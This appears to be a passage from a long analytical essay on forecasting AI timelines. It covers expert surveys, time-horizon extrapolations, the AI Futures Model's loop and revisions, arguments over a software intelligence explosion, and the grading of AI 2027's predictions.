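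The survey found little acceleration only in its early answers, though it is often described as finding little overall. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) counts four people who saw progress speeding up, three who saw no change, two who saw it slowing down and six who gave no answer. The summary in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* mentions only one person who saw acceleration, though the table below it lists all four. Nobody reported acceleration in 2012. The four who did answered between 2014 and 2016, and three of them said it had begun only a few years earlier. Deep learning spread through the field at roughly that time, but with so few people the pattern could be chance.

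### Why acceleration matters more than the fraction

If a field covers 10% of the distance to human-level intelligence in 20 years and continues at the same rate, the other 90% takes 180 years. If its rate has instead been doubling every five years and keeps doubling, the other 90% takes about 16 years. If it covered one unit in the first five years, it covered 2, 4 and 8 units in the next three five-year periods, or 15 in total. Those 15 units are 10% of the distance, so 135 remain. The field covers 16, 32 and 64 units in the next 15 years, and the last 23 units take less than a year at its new speed.

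More generally, if a field has covered a fraction f of the distance in W years, and its rate doubles every d years, the remaining time is

T = d × log₂(1 + ((1 − f)/f) × (1 − 2^(−W/d)))

| Covered in 20 years | Wait at a constant rate | Wait if the rate doubles every 10 years | Wait if it doubles every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 years | 62 years | 33 years |
| 5% | 380 years | 39 years | 21 years |
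| 10% | 180 years | 30 years | 16 years |
| 20% | 80 years | 20 years | 11 years |

At a constant rate, the wait in the top row is 25 times as long as in the bottom row. If the rate doubles every five years, it is only three times as long. A forecaster can therefore badly misjudge the fraction and still get a reasonable date, but misjudging the acceleration can put the date off by a century or more. The short waits depend on the acceleration continuing to the end. In the 16-year case, the field finishes at more than nine times its present speed.

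AI Impacts extrapolated the answers Hanson had collected at a constant rate and got a median wait of 372 years from 2020. The same calculation with answers from its own 2016 survey gave 36 years. Experience explains part of the difference, since Hanson had asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. In the 2016 survey, answers from the eight people with that much experience implied a wait of 142 years, and answers from those with less than ten years implied 24.

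Acceleration would produce this pattern. In the example above, someone who joined the field five years ago has seen it cover 8 units. At that rate, they would predict that the remaining 135 units will take another 84 years. A colleague who joined 20 years ago would predict 180 years, and both predictions would be far too late. But the pattern may also arise because newcomers overrate what happened while they were there.

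In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, Grace (2015) suggests other reasons why people who expected human-level AI in 30 or 40 years also said their fields had made little progress. People tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Researchers may expect a few fast-growing subfields to produce human-level AI without the rest. Hanson's conversational method may have encouraged agreement with his own view. Researchers who are used to steady exponential growth may not call it acceleration. Someone whose field doubles its performance every five years could tell Hanson that nothing had sped up, even though in that case the wait for human-level AI is 16 years instead of 180.

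### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts put similar questions to far more people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 round, which had 352 respondents according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues emailed about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and offered them $50 to take a survey that lasted about 16 minutes.

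Each person who forecast a milestone gave three combinations of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points, then averaged the curves. The aggregate forecast is the year when the average curve reaches 50%.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Saw faster progress in the second half of their time in the area | 67% | 56% | 60% |
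| Saw faster progress in the first half | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| 10% chance that machines can do all tasks | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance that machines can do all tasks | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that machines can do all jobs | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The journal version of the study, from October 2025, has no round later than 2023, so all these answers predate reasoning models.

Grace and colleagues interpret the answers about the two halves as a sign that AI progress has accelerated over researchers' careers. That is plausible, but the median respondent in 2023 had worked in the area for only five years, so a typical answer compares one period of two and a half years with the next. People also remember recent work better, and many join an area because it is taking off. And the question doesn't measure the size of the change. If everyone thought progress had sped up by 5%, the result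 would be 100%, but if 60% of people noticed a tenfold speed-up, it would be 60%. The lower shares in 2022 and 2023 therefore don't show that acceleration had weakened.

The forecast dates are more confusing. The date for all tasks moved earlier by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Between 2022 and 2023, forecasts for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, moved earlier by an average of only one year, and 11 of them moved later. Of 18 tasks compared with 2016, 15 had moved later. So most researchers thought progress was speeding up, but as a group they postponed many milestones. Both can be true if the 2016 forecasts had assumed even faster progress, but this makes changes in expected dates a poor measure of how fast the field is moving.

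The researchers also asked whether progress would speed up once machines can do all tasks. One argument holds that if AI did nearly all research, a feedback loop would make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent in 2023 gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. The median estimate of the chance of a dramatic speed-up was only 20% within two years of machines being able to do all tasks, but 80% within 30 years.

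### How the wording changes the date

The forecasts for "all tasks" and "all jobs" were 69 years apart in 2023 and more than 60 years apart in every round, even though the two events should nearly coincide. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the answers differ so much.

The order of the questions may be part of the reason. Before giving a date for all jobs, people forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Machines can't do all jobs until they can do the hardest one, so people who have just named a very hard one will probably give a later date. The people who forecast "all tasks" did not answer these questions first. They were also told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, while people asked about jobs were not. In their preprint,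 Grace and colleagues add that some people may have thought of physical work only when they read about jobs, or ignored the instruction to judge what is feasible rather than what employers would adopt.

A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. The researchers randomly divided the respondents into two groups. They asked one group how many years it would take to reach probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other for the probabilities after fixed numbers of years. For all tasks, the forecasts reached a 50% chance after 17 years when people supplied the years, and after 34 when they supplied the probabilities. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so the researchers weighted them equally, which produced the combined forecast of 24 years.

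The wording of a question can have an enormous effect on estimates of very small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a forum post, mentions an earlier survey by the institute in which a change of wording altered the public's estimates of the risk of human extinction by a factor of 750,000. AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they are more used to working with numbers.

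Comparisons between survey rounds are more reliable than the dates themselves because every round used the same mix of wordings. In 2022, the combined forecast was 37 years until AI could do all tasks. Even the longer of the two 2023 estimates was shorter, at 34 years, so researchers did come to expect this sooner.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, surveys the same people repeatedly. It includes 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Superforecasters are people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers.

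LEAP's best-known result on pace comes from *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress, leaving 49% for "moderate". In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society.

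However, the institute had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, so these figures are not probabilities, as *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out. Suppose one expert is sure that the panel will be divided and that 23% of it will choose "rapid". Another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both answer 23%, but only the second thinks the panel as a whole might choose "rapid". The institute later corrected its description.

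Critics also objected that even the slow scenario assumes considerable progress. It describes household robots that could plausibly meet a milestone Metaculus forecasters didn't expect until mid-2032. The institute replied that "best match" also covers outcomes slower than the slow scenario or faster than the rapid one. That is a fair defence, but it means that people who expect AI to stall and people who expect steady, modest gains may both choose "slow".

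The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon are easier to turn into a pace. In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the 80% time horizon, which then stood at 1.5 hours. Panellists forecast its value at the end of the year and the year in which it would reach eight hours. Each median implies a doubling time, taking the middle of the year for the eight-hour forecasts:

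| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon at the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Implied doubling time | 7 months | 7 months | 8 months |
| Year it reaches eight hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Implied doubling time | 21 months | 11 months | 56 months |

For the rest of 2026, experts expected time horizons to double roughly every seven months, as METR had first estimated, rather than at the faster rate seen since 2023. Over the longer period, their forecast implies progress only a third as fast. If they had extended their short-term rate, they would have predicted an eight-hour horizon in the autumn of 2027. Some may have expected a real slowdown, or doubted that METR would be able to measure such long horizons. People may also answer more cautiously when asked for a year than when asked for a number of hours.

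All three groups made similar forecasts for the end of 2026, but the public expected the eight-hour horizon seven years later than the experts and nine years later than the superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which was already above the public's median forecast for the end of the year. Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts here, although Todd (2026) writes in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress more than AI experts had.

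The median expert in LEAP gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The often-quoted median of 2050 is conditional on that happening. For a single forecaster with those views, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. On the same condition, experts gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065, so the overall chance would pass 50% in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of agreement, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047.

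LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can separate changes of opinion from changes in who answered. *Forecasting AI Progress* had done this on a small scale by matching 49 people's answers three years apart. In LEAP, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both in mid-2025 and in spring 2026. On a scale of technological impact where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9, the experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly moved. About 15% of the matched group raised their forecast by more than a full point and 11% lowered theirs by as much, so most people's long-term expectations changed only slightly over nine months of fast progress.

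### Who answers and what averaging can repair

In 2023, 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took the survey. If 60% of that group saw faster progress, the share among everyone contacted could be anything from 9% to 94%, depending on what the others would have said. The real uncertainty is much smaller if respondents resemble non-respondents, so Grace and colleagues used public information to compare samples of the two groups. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. Most such characteristics had no clear connection with forecasts, though people who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected machines to do all tasks 11 years sooner than others did.

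The invitations also described the topic vaguely, and only 7.6% of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when such machines would arrive. The survey therefore didn't mainly attract people with strong views about the future of AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may still overrepresent optimists about the field, and a comparison of jobs and citations can't rule that out. The shortage of people from industry, who may have seen unreleased models, probably matters more for judging the pace of progress today than it did in 2023.

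The 7.6% figure also shows how narrow the respondents' expertise is. A researcher may know how quickly speech recognition has improved without knowing how that bears on surgery or on AI as a whole. Asking people about their own area avoids some of this problem, but someone then has to combine the answers. AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. That could be wrong if one method can automate everything, because most other subfields may still be far from human level when it does.

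Some answers were also confused. In 2023, 206 people said something was less likely to happen by a later date than by an earlier one, which can't be right, and the researchers removed those answers. When the researchers asked how much slower progress would have been with half as much funding, data or other inputs, suspiciously many people answered 0% or 100%.

Averaging deals well with errors that differ from person to person, because guesses that are too early cancel guesses that are too late. It does nothing about an error that everyone shares. If each person's own error is typically s years and everyone also shares an error of b years, the typical error of an average of n people is

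√(b² + s²/n)

If s = 20 and b = 0, asking a hundred people reduces the error to 2 years. If b = 10, the error is 10.2 years with a hundred people and still 10 with ten thousand. The narrower confidence interval in the 2023 survey therefore reflects only the larger number of respondents, whose individual forecasts were still very far apart.

Randomly dividing the respondents showed that shared errors are large. The two groups, each with more than 800 people, should have held nearly the same beliefs, yet one gave an answer of 17 years and the other 34. Whatever the right answer is, at least one group was wrong by eight and a half years or more, and surveying ten times as many researchers would not have reduced that error. Combining the two wordings reduces the error only if one produces dates that are too early and the other produces dates that are too late. If both produce dates that are too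 late, their average will also be too late.

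## Turning a rate of progress into a date

Survey respondents rarely have to show how they reached their dates, but forecasters who build a model must state how capable AI is now, how capable it must become, and how the pace will change in between. The last assumption can matter as much as all the evidence about the current pace. In spring 2026, Todd thought that something like AGI would probably arrive in three to four years if existing trends merely continued, and could arrive in one to two if progress accelerated.

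### Three dates from one starting point

In May 2026, METR put the 80% time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Suppose AI can take over the coding at an AI company once that horizon reaches a year of full-time work, or about 2,000 hours. The horizon would have to grow 645-fold, or double 9.3 times, which would take 37 months at a constant four months per doubling.

If each doubling instead takes q times as long as the one before, n doublings take

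T = d × (1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q)

where d is the length of the first. With d at four months and q at 0.9, the first doubling takes 4 months, the second 3.6 and the third 3.2, and the horizon reaches a year of work after 25 months. With q at 1.1, the doublings get longer and the wait is 57 months.

| Horizon required | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant 4 months | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
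| One month of work | November 2027 | April 2028 | October 2028 |
| One year of work | June 2028 | June 2029 | February 2031 |
| Three years of work | August 2028 | December 2029 | June 2032 |

The assumed trend in doubling time also determines how much the threshold matters. Raising the threshold from one year of work to three delays the forecast date by six months if the doubling time stays constant, 16 months if it lengthens, and two months if it shortens. The curve with shortening doubling times reaches infinity in September 2029, so it would cross even a threshold of a thousand years of work before then.

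A year of new data would barely help anyone choose between the columns, because the three rules give horizons of 32, 25 and 21 hours for May 2027. Forecasters could not reliably distinguish these values using METR's suite, which is already too easy for Mythos Preview.

General planning skill, which Todd considered as a cause of Mythos Preview's jump, is a plausible mechanism for superexponential growth. There is also a logical argument for such growth. An AI that matched skilled people on tasks of every length would have no upper limit on its horizon, but an exponential curve gives a finite horizon at every date.

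One of Todd's readers had moved away from this position. If skills carried over so easily, a junior developer who became good at projects lasting several weeks would soon match a senior one at guiding a million-line project for years, which doesn't happen. Past data don't favour superexponential growth either, since Epoch AI got its best predictions from two straight lines on a logarithmic scale. But the mechanism concerns tasks much longer than those in the data, so the good fit of straight lines so far is weak evidence against it.

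### How the AI Futures Model works

The best-known attempt to calculate such dates is the AI Futures Model, which the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027* released in December 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The calculation runs in a loop:

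1. Effective compute drives capability. It grows as the leading company buys more chips and as its researchers improve the software. The August 2026 version starts from an ECI of 161, rising by 15 points a year.
2. The user sets the effective compute at which the Automated Coder arrives, meaning the point where a company would sooner lose its human software engineers than its coding AI.
3. On the way there, AI does a growing share of coding tasks. The model adds its work to that of the human engineers to get the total supply of coding labour.
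4. Coding labour, computation for experiments and "research taste", which is skill in choosing and interpreting experiments, together determine how fast software improves.
5. Better software raises effective compute, which makes AI better at coding and research, and the calculation returns to the third step.

Coding matters most early in the loop, and research taste matters most later. The milestones after the Automated Coder are the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and then Top-Expert-Dominating AI. A company would rather have a SAR and no human researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August the team added a delay, because a better training method improves a company's AI only after the company has trained a new model with it. The delay made very fast takeoffs less likely.

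The forecast date depends on the threshold in the second step, which nobody can observe. The original model set this threshold using the time horizon, and its forecast was extremely sensitive to whether growth was assumed to be superexponential. Changing only the parameter for how much easier or harder each doubling is than the last could move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049.

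In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also admit that it isn't clear which horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They therefore added two other ways to set the threshold.

They prefer coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track uplift minus 1 and assume it doubles at regular intervals. Daniel Kokotajlo's central guesses are an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

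This method is much less sensitive to the threshold. Setting the threshold at an uplift of 32, the full model's central figure, would add only three and a half months. The date depends more on the present uplift. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the figure from METR's second experiment with software developers, as roughly the lowest plausible value. Starting from 1.04 delays the date to the spring of 2030.

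The doubling time is also open to dispute. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. Adjusting for Mythos Preview being ahead of Anthropic's usual trend lengthens the doubling time to about three and a half months. Exaggeration by the staff would not greatly affect the rate unless it grew over time. Kokotajlo chose five months partly in deference to colleagues who thought the true rate was slower.

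The other new anchor is the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The user guesses what the leading company's revenue would be when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computation the company reserves for customers. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to five- to sevenfold. If the Automated Coder corresponded to a hundred times today's revenue, the company would reach that level in two years at tenfold growth and in about two years and seven months at sixfold growth.

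All three anchors gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. This agreement is weak evidence because he guessed the inputs to all three himself, and each anchor feeds into the same projection of effective compute. The team tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters but acknowledges that it may have unknowingly favoured its existing views.

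### The dates of April and August

Between January and August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to November 2027, and Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to January 2030. Most of the shift came in the April update. According to AI Futures Project, the two forecasters had switched to METR's newer suite of tasks, added three recent models, and cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

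Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he required from three years of work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant four-month doubling time, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months, roughly a third of his revision. Part of the shorter doubling time also came from METR's new mix of tasks. A good deal of the April shift therefore came from new judgements and a new test, and only some of it from faster AI progress.

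The August medians hide very different degrees of confidence:

| Forecaster | 10% chance of Automated Coder by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three forecasts assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows, and all include manual adjustments for things the model leaves out. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead cut the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly because AI's poor judgement and unreliability might come to limit how much it helps. These adjustments matter most for the late dates, where the date for a 90% chance can easily move by decades.

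### How METR's estimate became a 1.7-fold acceleration

METR's assessment of Anthropic upset these forecasts within three months. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, needed the part of the speed-up that came from AI, because that is the quantity their model produces. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up, with about 80% of the increase due to AI, gives

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

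METR's rounder figure of 2 gives 1.8 by the same method. Taking 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale instead gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. The choice of method therefore matters much less than the inputs. Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3, the first method gives results from 1.24 to 2.6. As 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) points out, the public evidence is also much better for the 1.9 than for the 80%, or for the 1.7 that depends on it.

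Even Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. The team responded by filtering the model. It kept only the simulated futures in which AI's contribution had reached the level METR's estimates implied, and looked at when those futures produced a SAR. It also tried several simpler extrapolations:

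| Method | Date for the Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, filtered for a 1.7-fold acceleration in November | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the extra uplift that each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

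The dates for research taste differ because the later one allows for uncertainty in the parameters. The two dates for uplift per ECI point differ because one is based on the staff's reports and the other on the assumption that AI had given no meaningful help until a year earlier.

The earliest date is the least robust. The filter keeps fewer than one in 25 simulations, those in which AI improves itself unusually fast, so it almost guarantees an early SAR. The date moves later if the simulations must also match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, because that rules out some of the fastest growth. If the correct figure for November is 1.24, at the low end of METR's range, then AI's contribution has barely changed since May and the filter has kept the wrong simulations.

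When an event that a model assigned a very low probability seems to happen, the model may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for such an error and reached no strong conclusion.

All the authors nevertheless came to expect a SAR in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. In August, even Kokotajlo had put the chance of one before 2029 at only 50%. The authors' estimates of the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

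In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction but put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if AI came nowhere near one by the end of 2028. He warned that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can change the date dramatically.

### Extrapolations that compound

Most of the simple methods in the table extend a recent trend and leave out the speedup that further automation would bring. Cotra includes that speedup, and what she calls the naive extrapolation of METR's findings leads to superintelligence within a year.

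Accelerating progress can bring a forecast date much closer, as a simplified example shows. Progress in this example is measured in years at the old human pace. The current pace is two such years per calendar year, and it doubles after every two years' worth of progress. The first two years' worth takes 12 months, the next two take 6 and the two after that take 3. Six years' worth therefore arrives in 21 months, instead of the 36 it would take at the starting pace. Even if the doubling continued forever, the total time would not exceed 24 months.

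If each doubling of the pace instead needs twice as much progress as the last (two years' worth, then four, then eight), every doubling takes 12 months. Progress still accelerates, but its pace remains finite, and the two cases look the same for the first year.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, express the difference as returns to software research. Call these returns r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort so far doubles. Once AI does all the research, doubling the efficiency of the software also doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. The next doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much work from twice the workforce, so it takes

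2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the last one. If r is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the one before and progress runs away. If r is 1, every doubling takes equally long. If r is 0.5, each needs four times the work of the previous one and takes twice as long, so progress slows down even though AI researchers are multiplying.

A newer toy model by Tom Davidson, which the November update includes, predicts superintelligence in about a year if a runaway loop exists. The prediction depends mostly on that condition, which Davidson doesn't treat as settled. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says that his own case for an intelligence explosion "could still go either way" and that he is less bullish than the AI Futures Project. He thinks METR's report is strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research and moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, two conclusions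 that people often draw together.

### What could hold the pace down

Davidson's doubts mostly concern computation. He breaks the feedback loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. METR's findings make the first stage look much stronger than he had thought and the third a bit stronger. His view of the second has hardly changed. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training computation, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour is nearly useless without more chips. Davidson finds a moderate view more plausible, that the supply of chips will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, and Anthropic's speed-up doesn't test that view.

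A cap of that kind would make the compounding forecasts too early without contradicting any data collected so far. In the stylised example, ten years' worth of progress takes a little over 23 months without a cap, but three years if the pace can never exceed four times the old one.

Some algorithms help only at large scale, so a company with a fixed supply of chips might also run out of improvements it could use. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that this weakens the case for a runaway loop but thinks the effect is small. Comparisons across many years of growing budgets overstate algorithmic progress because they include gains that came from scale. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure algorithmic progress every few months, and budgets grow much less in that time, so their figures should be only slightly too high.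 He asks the companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

Ideas also become harder to find, which is what a low r means. The evidence from Anthropic can't rule out a low r. By Cotra's estimate, labour there may have risen around tenfold while the pace doubled, but a single doubling is little evidence of how much labour the next one will take. In September, before METR's report, Naam (2026) set out a sceptic's view of the self-improvement loop in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

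Progress so far has also depended on inputs that may not keep growing at the same rate. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected growth in both training computation and human research staff to slow, which would reduce the pace of progress before counting any help from AI. If computation and algorithms each contribute half of progress, and growth in computation halves, algorithms have to improve 1.5 times as fast to keep the old pace. But investment has continued so far. In August, Halstead expected more spending on AI infrastructure than he had in December, when the team last updated the model's inputs.

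### Well-specified tasks and real jobs

The most concrete objection concerns the starting point. If horizons double every four months, Naam's extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026 would reach a year of work in September 2028. The 12-minute horizon on OpenAI's internal work would reach that length in February 2031, or in mid-2034 if real-work horizons double only every seven months. Naam also finds that the horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's.

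Forecasters can answer that their newer methods don't use the time horizon. The uplift anchor reflects how useful AI is in messy work, if staff judge this correctly. But the later stages of the model depend on research taste, which is much harder to measure than coding speed.

ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, a LessWrong post, changed the AI Futures model to explore this problem. His version divides taste in two. One part is knowing which small experiments will still work at large scale, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and others argue that AI can learn this because each large run provides a clear answer. The other part is knowing whether a better score means a better product or a real discovery, and feedback on that is slow and easy to game.

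The AI Futures model assumes that AI's research taste improves by three standard deviations of the spread among human researchers for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. ronbodkin keeps that rate for the first kind of taste but lowers it to half a standard deviation for the second. This change moves the arrival of Top-Expert-Dominating AI in his model from June 2027 to February 2029.

The 20-month difference comes mainly from the rate at which an AI's research taste improves, which nobody has measured well. An AI that had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026 would need to gain three standard deviations to surpass all but about one researcher in 740. With progress at 1.9 times the old pace, that would take six months at the higher rate and a little over three years at the lower one.

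Todd (2026) argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that people confuse AI being worse at some tasks with AI not improving at them. He finds rapid gains on nearly every kind of task that anyone has measured, including a benchmark of more than a thousand conceptual arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. He says AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and that skills learned on checkable tasks partly carry over to them. If existing trends continue for another four years, he thinks AI will probably be superhuman at many of these hard-to-check tasks.

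This is a good answer to anyone who expects a permanent barrier. It is a weaker defence of the prediction of a SAR in 2027, because Todd lists research taste among the few abilities that may be improving more slowly than average, and a two-year lag is longer than the gap between the competing dates. He adds that AI could discover a more efficient way to learn such skills, perhaps within a year, because researchers can check whether a learning algorithm works.

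Patel has moved in the same direction. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

### Adoption as the limit

On the "AI as normal technology" view, knowing when a powerful model will arrive wouldn't help much in predicting when life will change, because the pace of change depends on how quickly organisations can test AI, meet regulations, retrain staff and rebuild their work around it. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that many people who worry little about AI hold a version of this view, expecting AGI very soon but thinking it will take a long time to transform the world.

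Cotra proposes a way to measure the disagreement. Suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. How many years of progress, at the pace of the last two decades, would those fields make in each calendar year? Someone who thinks physical tests and factories are the limit might answer two, because a battery that has to survive years of use takes time to test, whoever designed it. Someone who expects AI to find ways around most such delays might answer ten or more.

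Slow adoption could also delay the technology itself. ronbodkin cites an argument by Tom Reed that most of the data needed for superintelligence outside coding will become available only once AI is used throughout the economy. If Reed is right, employers will have to adopt AI widely before developers can build a system that outperforms experts in every field.

This argument is much weaker against an early SAR. Only the company that builds an automated AI researcher has to adopt it, and that company already has the data, the experiments and a strong reason to use it.

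## Checking past forecasts of the pace

Some forecasts of AI's pace have already come due. To score one fairly, a grader needs a question with an exact measure, a date for the answer, and the value of the measure when the forecaster made the prediction. The simplest score is

pace ratio = (actual value − starting value) / (predicted value − starting value)

The ratio of actual to predicted progress is 1 if progress was on schedule and 0.5 if it was half as fast as predicted. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted that the best score on the coding test SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, so the ratio is about 0.2.

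If a forecast gives a date for reaching some level, the grader can divide the predicted wait by the actual one. In the scenario, company valuations reach $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion in April and reached $500 billion in October. That took six months instead of the predicted two, a ratio of one third.

### Grading AI 2027

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress on the scenario's quantitative measures was at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. Growth in computation was mostly on schedule, except possibly for the largest training run. AI's contribution to software research was well behind, mainly because the authors had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario.

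The 65% figure depends on how one combines the measures. A plain average of all 15 predictions, seven of which concerned computation, gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo think computation is a weaker indicator of how capable AI has become, so they averaged within each category first, which gives 58% to 66%. The score for a single measure can also depend on which forecast it is compared with. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasting team's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the team had published, which contained an error.

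The authors used the ratio to adjust their dates. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, or December 2027 to July 2029. They then moved the range to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected growth in computation and research staff to slow.

As more data came in, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the ratio to about 75% in July, and Lifland and colleagues raised it to 70% to 90% in August. For the August grading, they also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had lagged badly, so some of the improvement may come from the change in the list.

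An article on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while AI's help with research was at only 17% of the predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts revenue in September 2026 at $38 billion a year for the scenario's largest company and about $65 billion for Anthropic.

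A ratio below 1 also doesn't mean the authors were too optimistic. Todd notes that the scenario showed what they considered the single most likely course of events, which was faster than their median forecast. In the model trajectory they used for grading, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. Lifland's median at the time was 2030, at least 57 months after publication. That median implies a ratio of 0.4 or less if progress runs at a constant fraction of the scenario's pace, and actual progress has been much faster than that.

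### Behind schedule and five months ahead

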